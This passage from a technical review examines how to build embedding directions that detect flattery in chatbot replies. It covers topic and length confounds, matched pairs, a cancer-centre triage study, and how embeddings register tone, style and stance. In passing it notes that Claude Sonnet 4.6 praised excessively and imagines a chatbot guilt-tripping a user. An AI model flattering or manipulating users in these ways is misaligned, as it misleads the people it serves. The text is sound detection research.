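| Neutral, code | −0.31 | −0.71 |
| Neutral, essay | −0.31 | 0.57 |
| Flattering, code | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Flattering, essay | 0.31 | 0.71 |

A detector that flagged positive scores would flag the neutral answer about the essay and pass the flattering answer about code. The new direction has a cosine of 0.90 with the line from code to essays and only 0.42 with the flattery coordinate, so it mostly measures topic. The two answers used to build it still get the right scores, so testing it only on those would not reveal the problem.

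A milder skew causes the same errors. If seven in ten flattering examples are about essays and seven in ten neutral ones are about code, the neutral essay answer scores 0.23 and the flattering code answer scores −0.10, both still on the wrong side of zero, however many examples there are. Such skews arise easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively far more often on moral reasoning than on chemistry, so sorting its responses by flattery also sorts them by subject.

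In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted such a skew. They worked with a language model's activations rather than text embeddings, and added directions to those activations to change what the model wrote. For ten concepts, they drew about 90% of the examples from one of five topic groups, then computed a direction using a method closely related to the difference in means. This direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic. An LLM judge scored the steered text from 0 to 2, and the skew lowered the score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. When they subtracted the part of the direction along the planted topic, the score recovered to 0.583. This fix requires knowing which topic to subtract, and someone building a flattery direction often won't know.

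### Matched pairs

The usual remedy is to collect the examples in matched pairs, each with a flattering and a neutral answer to the same question. Let $t_i$ stand for what the two texts in pair *i* have in common, *q* for the quality, and $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ for everything else about each text. If these parts simply add up, then

$$x_i^{+} = t_i + q + r_i^{+}, \qquad x_i^{-} = t_i + r_i^{-}$$

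and the average difference over *N* pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^{+} - x_i^{-}) = q + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-})$$

Taking the difference within each pair approximately cancels the subject. The average of these differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so pairing doesn't change how the direction is calculated. It ensures that both groups cover the same subjects in the same proportions. The balanced direction in the worked example kept small negative entries for code and essays because the cancellation isn't exact.

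Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used such pairs to train activation probes for sycophancy. In one pair, a professor of geography believes that Bishkek is in Germany and asks the model where it believes the city is. One reply agrees, and the other says the city is in Kyrgyzstan. Their non-sycophantic examples also include replies that agree with a user who is right, which make up 29% of the total. A probe that had learned only to recognise agreement would misclassify these replies as sycophantic.

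The equivalent problem for flattery is deserved praise. If the neutral examples contain no praise, the direction will separate praise from no praise, and a reply that congratulates a student on a good proof will score as flattery. Adding such replies to the neutral examples would expose the problem, but it couldn't solve it where the same words could be deserved praise or flattery depending on the quality of the proof.

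The closest method for making pairs of AI responses comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and had a language model rewrite the answers to be more sycophantic but otherwise unchanged. They used the pairs to test which answer people, reward models (models that score the quality of a response) and LLM judges prefer, but one could also compute a flattery direction from the same pairs.

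One of their sample pairs differs in more than flattery. The plain answer to a question about the benefits of exercise is "Exercise provides multiple health benefits as shown by research". The sycophantic version opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and calls the question insightful. It is also longer (24 words compared with nine), has a chattier tone, and doesn't mention research. If most pairs differ in these ways too, averaging won't remove the differences, and the direction will include them along with the flattery.

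### Length, register and the habits of the generator

Length alone can shift an embedding. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and computed the average cosine between comments at each length. Between 10 and 150 words, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, which was. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Under BGE, a comment's cosine with the collection's average direction correlated at 0.60 with the logarithm of its length. If the flattering examples are longer than the neutral ones, *u* will probably point partly along that average direction.

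*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes such effects to pooling and to changes of meaning as a text goes on, rather than to length itself, and the first ten words of a comment do contain less information than the first 150. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no strong correlation between length and any single coordinate across 4,410 examples, but a direction could still add up small effects spread over many coordinates. Whatever the cause, the precaution is to match the lengths within each pair.

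Liu and Shu also used a simple check when they re-examined a finding that conservative discourse on Reddit, unlike liberal discourse, had become more uniform after 2022. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed everything but length from the comparison, and still reproduced 81% of the difference. Someone testing a flattery direction could similarly replace each training example with an unrelated text of the same length and rebuild the direction. If this placebo direction separates real flattering replies from neutral ones, length explains some of the original direction's ability to separate them.

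Register, the formality of the wording, is harder to hold constant because flattery tends to be chatty. A rewriter told to preserve register may still add exclamation marks. Including pairs that match formal flattery ("Your analysis displays rare discernment") with chatty neutral text ("Hmm, two months is pretty tight!") would help break this association.

The examples also carry the writing style of the model that produced them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned embedding models to identify which of five chatbots had written a response. The embedding models were right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 91.4% of the time after another model had paraphrased every response. This shows that the stylistic differences are present in the text, but because the embedding models were fine-tuned for this task, it doesn't show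 how much those differences would affect an off-the-shelf embedding. Even so, it would be unwise to take all the flattering examples from one chatbot and all the neutral ones from another.

The same applies when a person writes one side and a model rewrites it to produce the other. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that after a language model rewrote people's texts, classifiers more often predicted that the writers were older and had stronger moral concerns. A direction built from originals and rewrites could include such unrequested changes.

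Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting twice, a procedure that Bharadwaj and colleagues adopted. For flattery, a model rewrites a neutral answer to make it flattering, then rewrites the result to make it neutral again. The two rewrites form the pair, and the original is discarded. Reber and colleagues tested this by measuring whether starting with a vowel affects a reward model's score for a film review. It shouldn't, but they had planted typos only in the reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o changed it back to start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows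 no effect.

The proof behind this method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same whether the rewrite adds or removes the target attribute. This is plausible for typos, since GPT-4o corrects them either way. It is doubtful for length when the attribute is flattery, because adding flattery makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter. Double rewriting should therefore correct for the generator's general habits better than for length.

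One can measure what remains. *Beyond Agreement* (2024), a study of automated essay grading, compared rewritten essays with the originals on seven measures, including length, variety of vocabulary and complexity of syntax. For each it computed an effect size, the difference between the two averages in units of the pooled standard deviation *s*:

$$D = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{rewritten}} - \bar{x}_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

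A large *D* on length would be a reason to rewrite the flattery pairs before building anything from them. Another option is to remove known confounders from the embeddings, as *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) does for confounders such as a document's source. *STEB* (2026) describes embedding models that learn style from texts by the same author on different topics.

### A test on patients' questions

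The closest controlled test of the whole method comes from oncology. Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, wanted to detect risky questions before a hospital chatbot answered them. They embedded short search queries typed by patients, not AI responses, using four off-the-shelf embedding models without further training. With oncologists, they defined three scales, each running from 0 to 2:

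- Medical urgency runs from no urgent physical complaint ("I have a cough") to an emergency ("My face is swollen can't breathe").
- Psychological urgency runs from no expressed distress to suicidal intent ("I no longer want to live"). It grades the thought, however calmly the patient words it.
- Topic sensitivity runs from administrative questions ("Where do I go for screening?") to subjects such as prognosis and fertility, and ignores tone.

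The researchers started with 79,658 Czech queries from a cancer centre's website and grouped them by topic. The logs contained only 28 medical emergencies and two expressions of suicidal intent, which the researchers reserved for testing. For training, they instructed Gemini 3.5 Flash to rewrite harmless queries as serious ones on the same topic, with the same length and register. A second model graded each rewrite without access to the intended grade, and the researchers kept the rewrites whose intended grade it confirmed, which were 94% for medical urgency and 90% for psychological urgency. Each direction was the average difference between grade-2 queries and their grade-0 counterparts, based on 427, 395 and 553 grade-2 queries for the three scales respectively.

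Two oncologists independently graded 200 test queries, 90 real and 110 synthetic. The main results use the real ones. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of grades. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A difference of two grades counts four times as much as a difference of one. The first column shows how well the oncologists agreed with each other, and the rest show how well each method agreed with their final grades.

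| Scale | Two oncologists | Best direction | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Psychological urgency | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

On the two urgency scales, the directions did not differ significantly from either of the open-weight LLM graders (both gpt-oss models), and they processed queries about 30 times as fast as the smaller one. That is impressive for a single dot product, but the test used only 90 queries. Řeháček and colleagues calculate that they could establish equivalence only to within 0.18, so they might have missed a sizeable gap. Because the queries included so few real expressions of suicidal intent, the result of 0.81 for psychological urgency mainly shows that the direction separates distress from its absence.

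The reported result is also for the best combination of embedding model and instruction, which the researchers chose using the same real queries on which they report it. Some embedding models accept an instruction with the text, describing what the embedding is for. The researchers tried no instruction, a generic one, one describing the scale, and the scale instruction without its negative clauses. The fourth embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, accepts no instructions.

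| Embedding model | Scale | No instruction | Generic | Scale-specific | Scale-specific, no negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medical | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| | Psychological | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| | Topic | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Harrier-27B | Medical | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| | Psychological | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| | Topic | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
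| gemini-embedding-2 | Medical | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Psychological | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| | Topic | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| text-embedding-3-large | Medical | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| | Psychological | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| | Topic | 0.42 | – | – | – |

The generic instruction raised psychological urgency on Qwen3-8B from 0.67 to 0.81 and cut it on Harrier-27B from 0.62 to 0.09. Describing the scale helped with medical urgency on all three models that accept instructions, but its effect on the other two scales varied. Someone building a flattery direction therefore can't assume that a sensible instruction will help. They need one set of labelled responses to choose the combination of model and instruction, and another to report how well it works.

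To turn medical-urgency scores into grades, the researchers set two thresholds. Scores below −0.043 became grade 0, scores above 0.082 became grade 2, and those in between became grade 1. They tested this on 28 real emergencies labelled by GPT-5.4 rather than by the oncologists. The direction gave four of them grade 1 and none grade 0, while the LLM grader, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, gave eight of them grade 0. On the nine emergencies that the oncologists had labelled, the direction missed none and the LLM grader missed one. But the direction also escalated 19.5% of 133 harmless queries, while the LLM grader escalated none. A hospital can move the thresholds to get fewer missed emergencies but more false alarms, or the reverse. Anyone building a flattery detector has to make the same kind of choice.

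### The scale without matched pairs

Topic sensitivity did worst because its direction largely separated clinical questions from administrative ones, and did poorly at distinguishing ordinary clinical questions from emotionally heavy ones. Řeháček and colleagues had a matched grade-0 query for 79% of the grade-2 queries on medical urgency and 54% of those on psychological urgency. They compared most of the rest with the average grade-0 query on the same topic. For topic sensitivity they had no matched queries, and compared 82% of the grade-2 queries with the average of every grade-0 query in the collection. Those grade-0 queries were administrative, about things like appointments.

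To measure how far a score follows subject, they computed the share of its variance that topic explains, η². If $s_i$ is the score of text *i*, $\bar{s}$ the overall average, and $\bar{s}_k$ the average for topic *k*, which has $n_k$ texts, then

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar{s}_k - \bar{s})^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

Topic explained 81% of the variance for topic sensitivity, compared with 12% for medical and 22% for psychological urgency. Across the four answers in the worked example, topic explains 94% of the variance with the mismatched direction and none with the balanced one.

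The three scales also measure different things, so their results don't establish that matched pairs made the difference. Topic sensitivity grades the subject itself, so its scores should partly follow topic. A matched pair is also hard to imagine, because turning "Where do I go for screening?" into a sensitive question means changing what it is about. Řeháček and colleagues attribute the poor result to how they constructed the pairs and leave open whether a sensitivity direction exists. A more sophisticated classifier reached only 0.58. A cleaner experiment would be to rebuild the medical-urgency direction from unmatched queries and measure how much worse it got.

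### Testing a flattery direction

The controls in *CG-Probes* adapt well to flattery. The first step is to divide the data by subject, so that all the answers about small businesses, for example, are in either the training set or the test set. This prevents the direction from doing well merely because the test subjects also appeared in training. But if the flattering test answers are about poems and the neutral ones are about databases, a direction that separates code from essays may still do well on new subjects.

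The test set therefore needs matched pairs too. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) built several test sets for harmful replies by giving each prompt one harmful and one harmless reply. A probe that recognises only the topic scores no better than chance on these sets. Checkervarty tested activation probes, but the design works for any detector.

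The next step is the shuffled-label control described earlier, which detects flukes but not topic, so η² is still needed. When Řeháček and colleagues ran this control, performance fell to chance on all three scales, as it should, including topic sensitivity, the scale that had mostly learned topic. Macro-F1, an average of accuracy across the grades, fell by 0.37 for topic sensitivity, 0.32 for medical urgency and 0.49 for psychological urgency. Shuffling breaks the link between label and topic as thoroughly as the link between label and quality, so a direction that follows topic also passes.

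A more demanding test compares two changes to the same text. Take a neutral reply *x*, paraphrase it without making it any more flattering, and separately write a flattering version that keeps the same advice. A good direction should respond much more to the flattery than to the paraphrase. One way to write the ratio is

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } |s(x_{\text{flattering}}) - s(x)|}{\text{average of } |s(x_{\text{paraphrased}}) - s(x)|}$$

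In *CG-Probes*, changing the grade moved the score 3.7 times as much as a paraphrase did for medical urgency and 6.2 times as much for psychological urgency. The score moved in the expected direction 94–99% of the time. For topic sensitivity, the ratio was 1.9, and the score moved in the expected direction in only 78% of cases. Long chatbot replies may give different ratios from short queries, because paraphrasing can change more words and a sentence of praise makes up less of the reply.

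It also helps to compute the cosine between the flattery direction and directions for things it might be confused with, such as warmth, agreement and length. The cosines between the two urgency directions were 0.40 to 0.60. That may be reasonable for an illness that is both dangerous and frightening, but a similar overlap between flattery and warmth would produce the cross-talk described earlier.

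Flattery also comes in several kinds, and a direction built from praise of essays may not detect praise of a person's character. Checkervarty trained probes for a concept on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. The AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for whether a reply followed instructions. Within a single kind, 7 to 11 synthetic examples were typically enough for half the achievable improvement. If flattery probes transfer between kinds like the instruction-following ones, a hundred pairs spread over many kinds of praise will work better than a thousand about essays.

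The final test should use real responses labelled by people. In *CG-Probes*, the LLM graders scored 0.94–0.99 on synthetic queries and 0.64–0.89 on real ones, so a synthetic test set would have made them look nearly perfect. The medical-urgency direction scored about the same on both (0.63 and 0.65), which is some evidence that it doesn't merely detect Gemini's rewrites. Labels from a model can also mislead. The topic-sensitivity direction would have scored 0.15 higher against GPT-5.4's labels than against the oncologists'.

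## What embeddings register about tone, style and stance

Matched pairs can keep topic out of a direction, but they can't add information that the embedding lacks. A flattery direction works only if the vectors of flattering and neutral replies differ consistently. Flattery usually has a pleasant tone, often comes in a chatty style and tends to take the user's side. Embeddings preserve tone fairly well. They preserve some style, though differences in topic easily obscure it, and they capture the difference between agreement and disagreement poorly.

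### Tone

Psychologists often describe emotional tone by its valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) looked for a direction in GloVe word embeddings for each of these dimensions, using 13,915 English words that people had rated from 1 to 9 on each one.

Graded ratings allow a different construction from the difference in means. Plisiecki compressed the word vectors to fewer coordinates and fitted a regression:

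$$y_i = \alpha + \beta \cdot \tilde{x}_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the rating of word *i*, $\tilde{x}_i$ is its compressed vector and $\epsilon_i$ is the error. Converting β back to the original space and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction. The method would also suit flattery if raters scored replies from 0 to 10 instead of sorting them into two groups.

The fitted values correlated with the ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. The words nearest each end of a direction indicate roughly what it measures. *Stunning* and *wonderful* lie at the pleasant end of valence, and *heinous* and *vile* at the other. The calm end of arousal consists of words for household objects and the countryside, such as *shelf*, *drawer*, *cottage* and *meadow*. Because of this topic confound, a text about furniture would score as calm however excitedly someone wrote it.

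Plisiecki then applied the same regression to 58,009 Reddit comments that annotators had labelled with 27 emotions. This gave a direction for each emotion that predicts the share of annotators who chose it. After removing what the 27 directions had in common, Plisiecki compared each with the directions for valence, arousal and dominance. The results largely matched theories of emotion. Joy, admiration and love were pleasant, while anger and fear were unpleasant and higher in arousal than sadness or relief.

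Scores for single comments were much less accurate. Their correlation with the annotators' labels was 0.45 for gratitude and 0.44 for admiration, but only 0.12 for relief. The result for admiration is mildly encouraging for detecting flattery, because admiration is the closest of the 27 labels to praise. Approval, which is closer to agreement, had a correlation of only 0.17. The labels are less useful for detecting attempts to induce guilt, because they describe the emotion that a comment expresses, and a chatbot can try to make a mother feel guilty about her savings without expressing any remorse.

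Across the 27 emotions, dominance had a correlation of 0.96 with valence, so the "dominance" direction mostly measured pleasantness. Its high end even includes *wonderful*. This overlap hid a difference among the unpleasant emotions. After Plisiecki removed the part of dominance that valence explains, anger, annoyance and disgust had more dominance than fear and nervousness, as theory predicts.

Such overlap is common. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) examined the vectors that language models look up for each token before any processing. These vectors are internal to the models, not embeddings of finished texts, but the method is the same one used earlier for words. The researchers built 28 directions, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of antonyms, and scored 301 words on each direction. The scores correlated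 with ratings by people in the United States at between 0.3 and 0.7.

Three components accounted for 40–55% of the variance in the 28 scores, compared with about 11% if the directions had been unrelated. In the Gemma models, the strongest component was essentially a scale from good to bad. The survey ratings had a similar structure, because people who call something soft also tend to call it kind. The overlap therefore reflects how people use these words, not just a defect in the vectors.

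Kozlowski and colleagues also moved words along one direction and measured how the model's judgements changed on the others. For instance, pushing *winter* towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to associate it with kindness. These side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions, reaching about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

None of this work tested flattery, but a flattery direction is very likely to overlap with general positivity. Matching the topic within each pair doesn't help, because the flattering answer will nearly always be the more positive one. Suppose that the flattery direction *u* has a cosine of 0.6 with a positivity direction *v*. One can remove the shared part and rescale what is left:

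$$w = \frac{u - (u \cdot v)\,v}{\lVert u - (u \cdot v)\,v \rVert}$$

In this case *u* = 0.6*v* + 0.8*w*. The table shows the positions of three imaginary replies along *v* and *w*, measured from the baseline.

| Reply | Along *v* | Along *w* | Score along *u* | Score with positivity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, no flattery | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Restrained flattery | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
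| Gushing flattery | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The original direction doesn't separate the cheerful reply from the restrained flattery. The corrected one does, but it gives restrained and gushing flattery the same score, though most people would probably call the gushing reply more flattering. Similarly, when Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the token vectors, which removes much of the overlap between directions, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. It may be better to skip the correction and add cheerful but unflattering replies to the neutral examples, such as "Good luck with the bakery! Two months is very short, though."

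A direction for guilt has the opposite problem. If every guilt-tripping example is gloomy and every neutral one is calm, a frank warning that the user could lose her savings will score as manipulation. The neutral examples should therefore include chatbot responses that deliver bad news honestly.

### Style

Style embeddings usually come from training on authorship, because texts with known authors need no further labels. The model receives an anchor text *a*, a second text *s* by the same author and a text *b* by somebody else. Training reduces the loss

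$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; d(a,s) - d(a,b) + m\bigr)$$

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero once the other author's text is further from the anchor than the same author's text by at least the margin *m*. The assumption is that people keep their writing habits from one text to the next. Unfortunately, they also keep their interests. If *a* and *s* are both about dogs and *b* is about tax, the model can bring the loss down by recognising dogs.

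Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to reduce models' reliance on topic when recognising authors. They trained models on Reddit comments to tell whether a comment was by the same author as another or by someone else. The other person's comment was drawn at random, from the same forum, or from the same conversation, where topic is of little use. The model trained with random comments had an AUROC of 0.77 when tested on random comments, but only 0.58, not far above guessing, when tested within a single conversation. The model trained with comments from the same conversation scored 0.71 and 0.69 on the same two tests, so it relied much less on topic.

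The STEL-or-Content test sets style directly against content. For example, a model might be given the informal sentence "u should def check the rent first" and two candidates to compare with it. One has the same content in a formal style, "One should verify the rent beforehand." The other is informal but about something else, "gonna rain all day lol". The model passes if it places the first sentence closer to the one about rain. The original STEL test is easier because the model only has to match sentences by style, and content can't influence the choice. Guessing gives 0.50 on both tests.

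| Test | RoBERTa before training | Trained with random *b* | Trained with *b* from the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original STEL | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| STEL-or-Content, all | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Formal or informal | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Complex or simple | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Contractions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Digits for letters | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

RoBERTa is a general language model not trained to compare texts by author or meaning. It matched styles correctly 80% of the time when content favored neither answer, and 5% of the time when content favored the wrong one. Its vectors clearly contain information about style, but content affects their cosine similarity much more. Training with same-conversation comments raised the overall score to 0.42, which is still worse than guessing, although the score for formality was 0.69.

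The same-content candidate often shares many words with the anchor, so a score of 0.50 is hard to reach, and in some test items that candidate may in fact be closer in style. A model could also score well just by choosing the candidate that shares less content with the anchor. Wegmann and colleagues argue that their model had not learned to do this, since it recognised authors about equally well whether or not topic was a useful clue.

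They grouped its embeddings into seven clusters to see what it had learned. In one cluster, 97% of comments lacked a final punctuation mark, compared with 37% elsewhere. Another contained most of the comments with "i" in place of "I", and a third differed in the shape of its apostrophes. Chatbots rarely vary in these ways from one reply to the next, so the habits that distinguish Reddit users may have little to do with how a chatbot flatters.

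Other evidence shows that models can learn style when it helps with the task they are trained on. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, Wang's survey of literature up to September 2026, describes an experiment in which Zhu and Jurgens (2021) masked the content words in Amazon reviews. A model retrained on the masked text recognised authors almost as well (its F1, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.831 to 0.786). But a model given only the content words reached 0.795, so either kind of evidence alone worked nearly as well as both together.

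Paraphrasing is another test, since it should barely affect a model that uses only topic. Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked candidate authors for each text and averaged 1 divided by the correct author's rank, so a perfect score is 1. Paraphrasing lowered this score by 0.169 for a model trained on 100,000 authors and by 0.261 for one trained on five million. The models evidently used the wording, although a paraphrase can also change the content slightly. The larger training set made the method more sensitive to paraphrasing, which matters if users can ask a second chatbot to reword the first one's reply.

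An experiment with Bible translations shows that a classifier readily ignores style when content is enough to predict the label. The translations express the same content in different styles, so Liu and colleagues (2026) could control how well content predicted the label. A classifier trained on data where content predicted the label perfectly was right 94.9% of the time on similar data, but only 55.3% of the time once content stopped helping, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier trained where content was useless scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. The first classifier therefore hardly used the style information available to it, which is a good argument for using matched pairs.

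A special style embedding may not be necessary. Wang reports that Kulumba and colleagues (2026) could recover word length, punctuation density and the frequency of function words equally well from models trained on authorship and from an ordinary one. The method of comparing texts made the difference. Two models had the same starting point and training data, and differed only in that one reduced each text to an average vector while the other compared texts piece by piece. The correct texts appeared among the top 20 results 12% of the time with the first model and 50% of the time with the second. This is another reason to score the sentences of long chatbot replies separately.

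Researchers have also tried to separate style from content more directly. StyleDistance (2025) trains on generated sentences that have the same meaning but differ in one stylistic feature, such as formality. In *paraphrase inversion* (2026), a language model paraphrases human texts, and a second system learns to reconstruct the originals. An encoder with fixed parameters supplies the meaning, so the trainable encoder should learn only what the paraphrase lost. The trainable encoder reached an AUROC of 0.74 at recognising authors, against 0.78 for LUAR, a leading authorship model, and scored 84% on the original STEL test. The separation is still incomplete, and no model on the STEB benchmark did well at both retrieving texts by the same author and staying independent of content. LUAR had the best retrieval score, 77.64 out of 100, but scored only 0.106 for independence. A model trained on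 Reddit conversations scored 0.323 for independence and 45.87 for retrieval.

Authorship training works against finding a flattery direction in an embedding, because it would push together a chatbot's flattering and neutral replies, which have the same author. An authorship embedding could still help to check whether the flattering and neutral examples come from different chatbots. The StyleDistance recipe is more promising, because one could generate flattering and neutral versions of the same advice and train on that difference, though none of these studies did so.

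### Stance

Embeddings register stance less well than tone or style, and sycophantic agreement depends on stance. A single *not* can turn agreement into disagreement while barely changing the text. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a close paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". The paraphrase should be closer to the original, but with the embedding model bge-large-en-v1.5 its cosine similarity was 0.89, against 0.94 for the negation. Eight of nine models placed the negation closer, and the ninth gave both the same score.

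Cao then negated sentences from a standard collection of pairs that people had rated for similarity, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For pairs rated below 0.2, a sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 99% of cases, which is reasonable because the negation at least concerns the same subject. But the same was true in 52% of cases for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and in 23% for near-paraphrases rated above 0.8, so the models represent a sentence and its negation as roughly equivalent.

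The rating scale partly explains this. It runs from "different topics" to "completely equivalent" and has no separate rating for contradiction, so a model can do well on the usual tests even if it places "The horse is white" close to "The horse is not white".

"You are right" and "you are not right" have similar embeddings for the same reasons. Suppose each opens an otherwise identical 80-word reply about rent, wages and opening hours. The replies share a topic, and if the model averages its token vectors, *not* contributes only about one eightieth of the average. It also changes the vectors of neighbouring words, especially *right*, but the vectors for the rest of the reply will be nearly the same. Cao didn't measure this pair, and the exact cosine would depend on the model and the rest of the reply.

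A high cosine doesn't prove that a direction would fail, however. For vectors of length 1, the distance between two texts is

$$\lVert a - b \rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(a,b)}$$

When the unit-length embeddings of a reply and its negation have a cosine similarity of 0.94, the distance between them is 0.35. If negation always shifted the embedding in the same direction, a projection onto that direction could capture the full 0.35 and easily separate the two replies. The difficulty is that the shift may vary from one sentence to the next.

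Cao's repair suggests that it is partly consistent. It leaves the embedding model unchanged and gives more weight to the coordinates that distinguish paraphrases from negations. For each text $T_i$ with paraphrase $P_i$ and negation $N_i$, let $c_k(T_i,P_i)$ be the contribution of coordinate *k* to their cosine. The average advantage of that coordinate over *N* examples, and its weight, are

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[c_k(T_i,P_i) - c_k(T_i,N_i)\bigr], \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar{v}_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar{v}_j}}$$

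after dividing the advantages by the largest of them. The constant *a* controls how strongly the weights favour the useful coordinates.

On simple negation, the weights raised the share of correct choices between paraphrase and negation from 77% to 82%, averaged over eight recent models, but lowered correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point. A harder test combines negation with antonyms, so that a model has to match "not open" with "closed", for example. With three candidates to choose from, guessing gives 33%. The eight models averaged 59%, while the older all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31%. Weights learned from simple negation added only two points, but 200 training examples from the harder test raised the average to 74%. The embeddings therefore contained more information about negation than plain cosine similarity showed, though weights learned for one form of negation transferred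 poorly to the other.

A reply can disagree without using the word *not* ("you are wrong") or agree while using it ("you are not wrong"). An embedding direction built only from "you are right" and "you are not right" might therefore detect the word rather than the disagreement. The training pairs should include all four forms, along with replies that disagree by giving a different figure.

An embedding model that handled negation perfectly could still miss stance, because stance is a relation between a reply and a claim. The reply's embedding contains it only if the reply makes it explicit. For example, "Expect to break even in month two" agrees with a user who predicted month two and contradicts a user who predicted a later month.

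### Similarity and stance scores

One alternative is an entailment model, a classifier that reads two texts together and estimates whether the first supports or contradicts the second. For an utterance *x* and a statement *a*, *COMPASS 2.0* computes the stance score

$$\text{stance}(x,a) = P(\text{support}) - P(\text{contradict})$$

which runs from −1 to 1. For one example utterance, the study compared a statement about the relationship between therapist and client with the reversed version of that statement. The cosine was 0.68 with the statement and 0.71 with its reversal. The stance scores were 0.09 and −0.99. The entailment model found little support for the statement but clearly recognised that the utterance contradicted the reversal.

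This is a problem for the contrast score described earlier. In a questionnaire about the therapeutic relationship, statements describing a good relationship were as similar to the reversed statements as to one another, with an average cosine of 0.55 in both cases. Subtracting one similarity from the other therefore leaves mainly differences in subject and wording. Across 786 therapy sessions, the amount of talk about the relationship explained 91% of the variance in one such score for clients. A client could score highly just by talking about the therapist, whether to praise him or to complain.

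Whether stance scores do better in practice depends on the test. *COMPASS 2.0* used both methods to separate high-quality from low-quality counselling sessions in two collections. The table gives the AUROC for both methods and for an older similarity score from the same line of research.

| Score | First collection (133 sessions) | Second collection (184 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | 0.55 | 0.68 |
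| Similarity to the same items | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Older similarity score | 0.78 | 0.65 |

In the first collection, stance scores were no better than guessing, and similarity did better. In the second, designated in advance as decisive, stance scores did better than similarity to the same items, but the advantage of 0.117 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.232 and narrowly missed the criterion for superiority. Most of these sessions were demonstrations, and the labels rated the quality of the counselling rather than the relationship. Sessions that spend more time on the relationship may also be better sessions, in which case a measure of topic could predict the labels without capturing stance.

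Stance scoring had a clearer advantage in results on depression. The study scored interviews with 189 people, and then with 86 others, against the items of a depression questionnaire. The stance-based totals correlated with people's own answers at 0.54 in the first group and 0.57 in the second. Similarity scores from two embedding models correlated at 0.15 and 0.39 for MiniLM, and 0.26 and 0.53 for bge. After the study controlled for interview length and how much people talked about the questionnaire's subjects, the stance correlations were 0.52 and 0.49. MiniLM's fell to 0.07 and 0.12, and bge's to 0.16 and 0.40.

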